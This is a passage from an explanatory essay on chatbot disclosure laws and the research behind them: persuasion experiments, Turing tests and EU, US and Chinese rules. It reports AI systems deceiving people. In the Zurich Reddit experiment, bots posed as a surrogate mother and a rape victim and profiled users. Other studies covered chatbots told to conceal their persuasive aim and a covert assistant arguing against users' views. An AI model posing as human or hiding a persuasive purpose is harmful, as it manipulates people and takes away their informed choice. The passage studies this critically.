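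In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 790 people chat with a bot that asked them to donate any part of their $2 participation payment to Save the Children. The bot was called either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", and this label appeared beside every message. Before asking for a donation, the bot asked personal questions (such as whether the participant had children), impersonal questions, both, or neither.

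The label hardly changed whether people thought they were talking to a human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1 per cent thought so, compared with 34.3 per cent of those who saw only "Jessie". The researchers reported no significant effect of the label on donations in the whole sample, but this could hardly have tested the effect of belief, since the two groups' beliefs were so similar.

Shi and colleagues therefore compared people by whether they thought their partner was human. Those who did had about 1.5 times the odds of donating, and personal questions worked better on them. They also rated the partner as warmer, more competent and more sincere. The researchers concluded that perceiving the bot as human makes people more likely to donate.

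The way the bot worked suggests that people's decisions about donating also affected whether they thought it was human. When someone agreed to donate, the bot asked for the amount, tried once to raise it, and thanked them. When someone declined, it went through a fixed series of appeals. One participant identified it as a bot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". People who refused therefore saw more of its mechanical behaviour and had more reason to decide that it was a machine. The bot also sometimes misunderstood what people wrote, which could both reveal that it was a machine and lose a donation.

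Among people who believed the label they saw, the researchers also found that "Jessie (bot)" reduced the odds of donating by about 40 per cent. If the labels were evenly divided, this analysis kept roughly 135 of the 395 people who saw "Jessie" and 252 of the 395 who saw "Jessie (bot)". Like Ballot and colleagues' exclusions, this selection made the groups less comparable, because people may have taken the bot for a human mainly when the conversation went well.

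People who saw the name "Jessie" but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the discomfort people feel with a machine that seems almost human. These participants may also have resented what looked like a deception, or had the worst conversations. If resentment was the reason, a charity that gives its bot a human name could gain donations from people who believe the bot is human but lose them from people who suspect it isn't.

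Overall, 45 per cent of participants donated, compared with 54 per cent in earlier research where people did the asking. This comparison is between two separate studies and doesn't separate the effect of the label from that of the persuader's skill. The bot chose its appeals from a collection of human messages and followed a fixed agenda, so its results are a poor guide to how current models would perform. By 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had found AI systems more persuasive than professional canvassers.

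### Customer service

Customers may react unusually strongly to a sales call because they did not ask for it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of encounters, from ordering coffee to receiving financial advice. It pools 943 effects from 327 studies, published between 2000 and June 2023, that compared robots, chatbots or algorithms with human employees. The results are correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1. A negative *r* means that customers responded less favourably to the machine, and an *r* of 0.1 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2.

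The average was −0.13, equivalent to a *d* of about −0.26. Customers rated the machines as much less humanlike (−0.38), less warm (−0.23) and slightly less competent (−0.14). They also had weaker intentions to use the machine (−0.22) or to deal with the firm (−0.12). But the averages for their actual behaviour, including whether they chose the machine or bought from the firm, were all within 0.04 of zero. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that customers are sceptical of machines but choose or buy from them as if they were people.

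Their data do not quite justify this conclusion for chatbots. Only seven of the results measure how customers behaved towards a firm after dealing with a chatbot, and the 95 per cent interval around their average extends more than 0.2 in either direction, so they are compatible with a moderate disadvantage or advantage. The average could also be close to zero even if sales fell sharply in one setting, as they did after the bot's disclosure in the phone calls.

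Fewer than a third of the studies observed real interactions, and the rest asked people to imagine a scenario. The human and the machine could also differ in skill, so the average effect on behaviour may be near zero because the machine's better service offset the negative effect of its label. This happened when people felt equally heard by an AI and a human.

The setting changed the result considerably. In embarrassing situations, such as buying treatment for a fungal infection, the researchers' model predicts that customers respond better to a chatbot than to a person (*r* = 0.28). Customers also minded a machine less when the outcome was bad, such as a refused loan, perhaps because rejection by a program feels less personal. Both findings fit the idea that people worry about what another person thinks of them.

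Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) extended the search to November 2025 in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, but did not analyse behaviour. Of their 1,191 effects, 999 compare machines with people and the rest are correlations between different customer responses. Machines' disadvantages in warmth (−0.25), competence (−0.13) and intentions towards the firm (−0.13) were almost the same as before.

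Language models may have changed customers' attitudes despite this stability. Most of the results Miederer and colleagues analysed come from the earlier dataset, so even a sharp recent change would hardly move the average. Analysing the studies from 2024 and 2025 separately would be more informative.

They also sorted the tasks by what customers stood to lose. When a task could hurt a customer's self-esteem, as when a pupil gives a tutor a wrong answer, the machine's disadvantage in competence disappeared. The disadvantage was −0.42 when bystanders could see the customer struggle and −0.14 when no bystanders were present. A machine may relieve customers of the fear that an employee will judge them, but bystanders can still do so. The coders classified existing studies, so tasks with bystanders may have differed in other ways, such as involving more physical robots, which customers tend to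 find less warm than chatbots.

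## What people believe when nobody tells them, and what disclosure changes

When a company tells customers that they are dealing with a machine, it can correct only those who had taken the machine for a person. How much disclosure reduces the machine's influence therefore depends on how many people would otherwise make that mistake and on how much the mistake increases its influence on them.

### How often people mistake a machine for a person

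A *Turing test* measures how often people mistake a program for a person in conversation. In the two-party version, each participant talks to one partner and judges whether it was a person or a program. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used this version with five-minute text conversations. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, and 67 per cent for real people. If half of the partners were people and half were GPT-4, participants would be right about 57 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

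Jones and Bergen then ran a three-party test, in a study first released in 2025. An interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time and had to decide which was the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it had been told to adopt a specific human character and style. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as the people it competed against (56 per cent). Without those instructions, the rate fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama 3.1.

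Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. They knew that one of their two partners was a machine, so even someone who found both convincing had to reject one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many people would believe that a lone chatbot was human. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, interrogators would choose it half of the time. They chose GPT-4.5 more often because it seemed more human than the actual person, partly because it made the kinds of mistakes that people make.

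*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) later found similar confusion in Finnish. It had predicted that people would identify a language model more often than chance, because the model would struggle with Finnish language and culture. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is small, so the true rate of correct answers, based on the 33 judges who decided, could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 68 per cent. Finns may still be moderately good at spotting the model.

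Speech has been harder to fake than text. None of the voice systems tested in *Human or Machine* (2026) passed, while listeners judged real conversations between people to be human up to 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Listeners could identify synthetic speech even when the script closely resembled a real conversation, so the sound was at least part of the problem. Voice models have improved quickly, so these results may already be out of date. Listeners' experience with AI predicted their accuracy better than their demographics did, although younger listeners were also more accurate than older ones.

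Few people in everyday life are as alert as an interrogator, and most probably judge from the setting. They expect software in a chat window on a company's website and other people in a discussion forum. How the program presents itself also matters. In the experiment on advice by Jones, Wong and colleagues, 94 per cent of people recognised GPT-5 as an AI, yet about a third of Shi and colleagues' participants had taken a much cruder donation bot for a person. Because the rate at which people mistake machines for humans varies, researchers who want to know what effect a disclosure will have need to measure belief in the setting where people will see it.

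### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, had good reason to expect that they were talking with people. They post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use generative AI to manipulate public opinion.

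*How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best in a tournament, and the researchers posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and some were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

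The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the tailored comments succeeded 18 per cent of the time and the generic ones 17 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human users. It also reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, which is only about 8 per cent, so the researchers presumably calculated the higher rates from a smaller set of comments.

The experiment cannot show how much the comments gained from passing as human, because nobody saw them with an AI label. The generic comments succeeded 17 per cent of the time, and a label might have lowered that to 16 per cent or to 2. The researchers instead compared AI-written comments with human-written ones, among readers who presumably took both for human. That comparison was uneven, because human users choose which posts to answer and sometimes write hastily, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives.

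An AI label would also have shown readers that the personal experiences in the comments were invented. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released, and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity in the first person. One account posed as a surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. A reader who learned that an AI had written this comment would lose the mother's experience as evidence, as well as a human source. A label would therefore probably have reduced persuasion more on this forum than it did in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, where the message relied on public evidence.

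The ethical objections concerned consent as well as deception. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They said that they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators objected to the profiling of users and to bots that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. According to The Decoder, the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent.

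A university ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university then promised to review how it assesses such research, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

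The importance of the subject is a weak justification for experimenting on people without their consent if researchers can study it with people who have agreed to take part. Ballot and colleagues recruited people who had consented in advance to studies involving deception, and OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView. Consent does have a scientific drawback, since people who expect deception are more likely to doubt a label that says "human", as many of Ballot and colleagues' participants did.

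Undisclosed bots may also reduce the influence of real people. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If they lose that trust, they may dismiss a real surrogate mother as another bot.

### How much an identity disclosure can change

A simple formula shows when an identity disclosure should matter. Suppose that a share *p* of a chatbot's users believe that it is human. Let *H* be its average influence on people who believe this, and *M* its average influence on people who believe it is a machine. Its average influence on all users is:

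*pH* + (1 − *p*)*M*

If a disclosure lowers the share who believe the chatbot is human from *p*₀ to *p*₁, average influence falls by:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*H* − *M*)

The effect of disclosure depends on the share of people whose belief it corrects and on how much a message's influence changes when people believe it came from a human rather than a machine. If either is close to zero, disclosure will do almost nothing.

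In an experiment on Covid-19 conspiracy theories, Ballot and colleagues estimated the gap at 5.88 points on a 100-point scale. It would be about 4 points if the people they excluded had responded like the AI-label group.

| Share corrected | Comparable case | Fall in influence if the gap is 5.88 points | Fall in influence if the gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | A chatbot that almost everyone recognises | 0.1 | 0.1 |
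| 54 per cent | GPT-4 in the two-party Turing test | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 70 per cent | A chatbot that seems human about as often as a real person did in that test | 4.1 | 2.8 |

If the gap is close to zero, as Boissin and colleagues' results suggest, every number in the last two columns is too. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 19 points, the 0.12-point fall in the first row is a *d* of 0.006, and researchers would need more than 400,000 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

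A disclosure can correct only a small fraction of the people who are mistaken. For example, adding "(bot)" to the name of Shi and colleagues' donation bot did not reduce the share of people who thought it was human. In that case, the formula predicts that the label has no effect, however much the belief matters.

The formula assumes that a disclosure works only by changing who people think they are talking to. A label could also affect people who already knew, perhaps by reminding them to be careful or by making the company seem honest. The formula also assumes that the people a disclosure corrects have the same gap as the participants in the experiment. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person may care unusually little about who is speaking, in which case correcting them would change less than the formula predicts. For older people, though, both terms in the formula may be larger. They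 were worse at recognising machines in the voice test, and the AI label reduced persuasion more among older participants in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment.

Belief is also a matter of degree. If influence rises in proportion to a person's confidence that the partner is human, *p* can be the average confidence rather than the share of people who believe it. Lowering someone's confidence from 60 to 10 per cent then has half the effect of lowering it from 100 to 0.

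The formula treats someone who learns partway through that they are talking to a machine like someone who knew from the start. But a person who finds out halfway through a conversation may resent the deception, or may already have changed their mind.

An estimate of the gap should also account for people who leave early. Ballot and colleagues measured the gap among people who finished the debate, so their estimate would miss an effect like the one in Luo and colleagues' sales calls, where disclosure made the calls much shorter.

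### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an identity disclosure in the kind of setting the first row describes, and compared it with an intent disclosure. The experiment ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Participants gave their opinion of one of 60 policies, chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and gave their opinion again. The researchers introduced the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, without telling them it was trying to persuade them.

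| Group | What participants saw | People | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | A card before the chat and a banner during it, identifying the partner as an AI chatbot | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | The same, plus the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and the fact that it would hide its goal | 497 | 6.3 points |

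Every participant had a conversation, so some of each shift may have come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice. Any such effect would apply equally to all three groups, so it does not affect the comparisons between them.

The half-point gap between the first two groups almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's initial opinions. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it, but it was redundant for almost everyone. Even in the group that saw no label, only 2 per cent thought their partner was human or were not sure, and nearly 30 per cent remembered seeing a label.

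The label could therefore correct at most 2 per cent of people, and the formula predicts a fall of about 0.1 points. The researchers could not rule out a fall of 2 points, but one that large would require a gap of about 100 points between a source believed to be human and one believed to be a machine (2 / 0.02 = 100), which is the whole scale. So we can learn almost nothing from this experiment about whether believing that a chatbot is human makes it more persuasive.

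Adding the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure alone (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3). This is more than the 4.1 points that the formula predicts from correcting 70 per cent of people about a chatbot's identity, although the two figures come from different topics and models. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, but this is slightly less impressive than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

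The intent disclosure seems to have worked as persuasion knowledge theory predicts. People who saw it scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that their partner was trying to influence them. They found the conversation more manipulative, silently argued back more and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it.

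Most of these answers came after people had given their final opinion, so those who weren't persuaded might have judged the chat manipulative in hindsight. Their messages during the chat are better evidence. In the intent group, 15.5 per cent explicitly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7 to 8 per cent in the other two groups.

Only 79.1 per cent of the intent group correctly recalled the intent disclosure, and 1.4 per cent of the identity group wrongly recalled one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this difference to estimate the effect on people who took the disclosure in. Their estimate for everyone, in this slightly different analysis, was 6.66 points:

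6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

This keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, so it avoids the bias from excluding people. But it assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who could not recall it, and some of them may have become warier and then forgotten why.

Participants learned three things at once: what opinion the chatbot was meant to promote, how it would try to persuade them, and that it would hide its goal. The third may explain much of the disclosure's effect, because people have reason to distrust someone who has orders to conceal a motive, even if they don't mind the motive itself. Some participants may also have reported less change because the researchers had just warned them about the attempt to persuade them, and they did not want to seem gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the effects of the three pieces of information,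 and they expect that people might pay less attention to such warnings after seeing many of them.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of why chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable effect from a simpler warning. When participants were explicitly told that the AI would try to persuade them, their confidence in the theory still fell by 9.1 points. The warning weakened the chatbot's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data were about 6.5 times more probable if it made no difference. The 95 per cent interval allows a weakening of up to 6.1 points, so it only narrowly excludes an effect as large as the 6.8 points Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found. Of all the changes to the chatbot or the procedure, only telling the chatbot to persuade without facts or reasoned counterarguments clearly made it less effective.

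The two experiments' results may differ because participants learned more from one warning than from the other. A person who has just described a conspiracy theory and receives a list of objections can see that the AI disagrees, so the warning adds little. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw no disclosure scored only about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness that their partner was trying to persuade them, which left more to learn. If this explanation is right, disclosing intent matters more when it corrects more people, as disclosing identity does. But *Just the Facts* also differed in topic, and its participants heard nothing about a campaign or a concealed goal, so these differences could explain the results instead.

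Disclosing intent has a drawback when the persuader is honest. A health service that uses a chatbot to answer doubts about a vaccine would probably also lose influence if it displayed the chatbot's instructions, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

### Hidden purpose and hidden identity

Even if disclosing a chatbot's purpose halves its influence, a chatbot that hides its purpose may still have little influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot with a hidden purpose in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

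Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open chatbot could have had more influence even if openness made its arguments less persuasive, because its conversations were entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy. Suppose that a full conversation about the policy moves people by 12 points if the chatbot's purpose is hidden and by 6 if it is open. If only one user in 20 has that conversation with the covert chatbot, its average effect is 12 / 20 = 0.6 points, a tenth of the open chatbot's.

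Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation. The same caution applies to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's estimates, since their participants had to complete at least two rounds of chat. Outside an experiment, many people might close the window as soon as they saw either disclosure. Disclosure would then reduce influence by more than 6.8 points among people who would otherwise have stayed, but would have no effect on those who would never have started the chat.

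The Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment reversed what was disclosed and what was hidden. Users of r/ChangeMyView knew that commenters wanted to change their minds, but not that some of the commenters were bots. The users these bots replied to had already asked for an argument, whereas people who use a chatbot for recipes and emails may seldom give it a chance to argue about economic policy.

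## Disclosure laws and the evidence behind them

Most laws on chatbots require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not what the AI is meant to make them think or do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing the use of AI had no detectable effect on persuasion, but disclosing the AI's purpose as well halved persuasion. Lawmakers also want disclosure for other reasons, such as preventing deception, that do not depend on whether it makes chatbots less persuasive.

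### The European rules

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act applies to *providers*, the companies that develop an AI system or put it into use under their own name. If the system interacts directly with people, the provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), but it did not postpone this duty. It gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

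Providers do not have to disclose an AI that would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not legally binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read this exception. The Commission would limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt, such as coding tools for professional developers or characters in a single-player game, and would not apply it to a chatbot on a company's help desk.

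Only 2 per cent of people who saw no label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment failed to recognise the AI. The European Commission rules out the exception for obvious AI when a system is open to the general public and children, older people or others may find the AI harder to recognise. This makes some sense even if a label tells most people nothing new, because 2 per cent of a chatbot's users would be 2 million people if it had 100 million users.

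Providers can choose how to disclose. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI, or a banner can state "You are interacting with an AI system". In the Commission's view, a notice in the terms and conditions does not suffice, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as when a chatbot gives health or financial advice or acts as a companion. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI if someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

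The rule does not cover an employee who uses AI to help write to a customer, because the customer is still dealing with a person. It is less clear whether the rule covers operations like the Zurich researchers' on Reddit. The European Commission says it covers AI bots on social media, but not AI-written replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent as the main participant in the conversation. The Zurich researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and a company that did the same might claim that its staff were the main participants. The Commission warns providers not to avoid disclosure merely because a human could review the replies.

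Authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but people who never suspect they were talking to a machine have no reason to complain.

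The AI Act also bans some manipulative systems, whether or not users are told they are machines. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that poses as a doctor to sell a useless cancer treatment could meet all these conditions. A chatbot that hides its purpose while arguing for a policy with accurate facts probably would not, because a change of opinion is rarely a significant harm.

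Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, comes closer to requiring disclosure of purpose. Advertisers must label political advertisements and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, they must also explain the main criteria. But the regulation does not govern chatbots, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, so it would not require a campaign to name itself when it uses a chatbot to make the same case.

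### Rules in the United States and China

American rules come mainly from the states. Congress was still considering several proposals in September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Two senators introduced one of them, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

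California's bot law, SB 1001, has applied since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable. SB 1001 is the only one of the main American rules that applies specifically to attempts at influence.

California's later law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers chatbots that maintain a relationship with a user over many conversations. LegiScan's *CA SB243* requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The EU has the opposite presumption, so the provider must disclose the AI unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with one. If 98 per cent of users recognise that a chatbot is a machine, its operator can argue that California requires no notice, but the EU would probably still require one.

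SB 243 is stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the chatbot must remind these users at least every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break. In September 2026, California replaced these duties with broader ones, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators that allow children must give them periodic notices in suitable language and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. The new duties start in July 2027, but the old ones appear to lapse that January, when most new California laws take effect. That would leave six months without any required reminders for minors.

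By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require disclosure that the chatbot is an AI. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that New York and Washington require reminders every three hours in long conversations. Washington also goes furthest in forbidding false claims, requiring operators to prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human.

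Tobey and colleagues note that all of these laws, except Hawaii's, exempt chatbots used for business purposes. The laws therefore mostly leave out sales calls, where disclosure had its largest measured effect. Other state laws partly fill this gap. Maine forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give clear notice. In Utah, most businesses must disclose their use of AI only if a customer clearly asks, but members of licensed professions must disclose it at the start of certain high-risk services.

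GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces a customer service law that California added in September 2026. The law applies to businesses with annual revenue above $500 million. They may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. When customers ask for a person, the business must also try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day, so customers who learn that they are talking to a machine can ask for a person instead.

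China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would require providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing of notice | Purpose disclosed? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 50(1)** | AI interacts directly with people, unless this is obvious | By the start of the first interaction | Not in general | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
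| **EU Regulation 2024/900** | Political advertising | With the advertisement | Partly, through the sponsor's name | Up to 6 per cent of annual income or turnover |
| **California SB 1001** | Bot misleads people about its identity to sell something or win votes | No set time | No | None of its own; general law on unfair competition |
| **California SB 243** | Companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | No set time for adults | No | Private lawsuits |
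| **California AB 1609** | Large business's service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | No set time | No | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 per violation |
| **New York** | Any AI companion | At the start and every three hours | No | Up to $15,000 a day |
| **Maine** | Chatbot in trade may mislead a reasonable consumer | No set time | No | General law on unfair trade practices |
| **Utah** | Customer asks, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk service | When asked, or at the start | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |

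Under SB 243, people can claim at least $1,000 per violation, according to Particle News' *California Enacts First Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots to Protect Minors*.

### Influence and trust

The European Commission wants Article 50 to reduce "manipulation at scale", among other risks. The evidence that an AI label does this is mixed. Labelling a chatbot as AI made it less persuasive in Ballot and colleagues' study, but not in Boissin and colleagues'. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, almost nobody mistook the chatbot for a human even without the label, so there were few false beliefs to correct.

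Reducing influence is also a benefit only when the influence is harmful. A label that makes a chatbot less persuasive when it spreads a conspiracy theory may weaken one arguing against the theory just as much. An identity disclosure is poorly suited to another, more precise aim of the Commission, which is to help people avoid relying too much on AI and *calibrate* their trust, so that they rely on a system more when it is more likely to be right.

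Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and people follow 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers. If a disclosure label lowers both rates to 70 per cent, people follow one fewer wrong answer (7 instead of 8) but nine fewer right ones (63 instead of 72). If the chatbot had answered only 40 questions correctly, the label would have led people to follow six fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones.

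To tell these cases apart, people need to know how often the chatbot is right, and the notice "You are interacting with an AI system" does not include that information. In the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues, an assistant that was always wrong was less than half as persuasive when people learned the right answers. A notice about how often a chatbot makes mistakes might therefore improve calibration more than a notice that it is an AI.

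### Deception and autonomy

Deceiving someone can be wrong even if it does not change what they do. Suppose a woman spends a month messaging someone she believes shares her illness, then discovers it was a program. She might have chosen the same treatment anyway, but the company running it let her believe something false about a relationship that mattered to her. The test of a law meant to prevent this is whether people know what they are talking to, not whether they are harder to persuade.

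Regulators could require companies to test their notices on ordinary users and ask them afterwards who they thought they were talking to. Some labels would fail this test, as the word "(bot)" did when it appeared beside the name of Shi and colleagues' donation bot. California's SB 1119 already requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use a chatbot's safety features.

The argument from deception also favours some triggers for disclosure over others. It supports California's rule for adults, because a notice prevents no deception if nobody would be misled. It counts against relying on customers to ask, as Utah mostly does, because someone who is completely deceived has no reason to ask. It also supports a ban on false claims to be human, because a company that makes one is deliberately creating a false belief, not just failing to correct it.

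People may also want to decide for themselves whether to deal with a machine. Some would rather receive sympathy from a person even if an AI would phrase it better, and others may not want to describe their debts to a program. The fall in sales when Luo and colleagues' bot identified itself was a loss for the company, but it also suggests that many customers cared whether they were dealing with a machine, which the company could have hidden from them.

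People are normally free to turn down a salesperson for bad reasons, and a company that profits from the sale is poorly placed to judge whether their reasons are good enough. This applies even though some of these customers may have acted out of prejudice and missed a product they would have liked, as an opponent of disclosure could argue.

### Accountability and trust between people

An AI label shows that a machine is producing the words, but not who is responsible for them. If a chatbot promises a refund, the customer needs to know which company has to pay it. The European Commission partly addresses this by saying that AI systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts should disclose whom they are acting for, as well as that they are AI. Knowing whom a system represents can also indicate its purpose, since one negotiating for a landlord is presumably meant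 to get a higher rent. Accountability is therefore a better argument for naming the operator than for an AI label alone.

Labels on bots may also help real people to be believed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 accounts on a forum are bots. If none of the bots identify themselves, a reader can be 90 per cent sure that an account belongs to a person. If nine of the bots identify themselves, only one of the 91 unlabelled accounts is a bot, so the reader can be about 99 per cent sure that an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

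The benefit depends on most operators obeying the law. If half the bots stay unlabeled but readers assume every bot has a label, the unlabeled ones become more credible than before. Even a well-enforced law may not restore much trust where people already expect machines. When Jones, Wong and colleagues paired people with a human advisor, about half thought the advisor was an AI.

### The costs of disclosure

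Disclosure can remove benefits to both sides. People cooperated less with bots they knew were bots, even though the bots were good partners, and they found the same reply less comforting when they thought an AI had written it. The people who lose that comfort are the ones laws on companion chatbots are meant to protect. Someone in distress may find it hurtful to be told mid-conversation that they are talking to a machine.

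Legislators may accept this drawback because they worry more about dependence. SB 1119, for example, requires operators to try to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. But the experiments on comfort measured how people felt just after reading a reply, so they cannot show whether reminders reduce dependence over several months. Reminders might also do little for users who are attached to a companion they have always known is an AI.

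Companies that comply may lose business to those that do not, unless the penalties are large enough. Suppose that an undisclosed chatbot contacts 10,000 customers, sells to 500 of them and earns $50 on each sale. If disclosure reduced sales by 80 per cent, to 100, it would cost the company 400 × $50 = $20,000. Under AB 1609, the maximum penalty would be $5,000 if a court counted the whole campaign as one violation, so the company would earn more by breaking the law. If the court counted each conversation separately, the maximum would be almost $100 million. The text does not specify how to count violations.

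People may also stop noticing the labels. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks providers to fit their notices to the situation. Experiments reveal little about the problem, because participants usually see a notice in only one conversation. A fixed schedule of reminders could make it worse. Someone in New York who talks to an AI companion for seven hours will see the same message at the start, after three hours and after six, whether or not they have forgotten that it is a machine. The Commission suggests an extra notice when a person seems confused, which would avoid needless repetition, but the provider would have to recognise the confusion.

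### Whether companies should disclose the purpose

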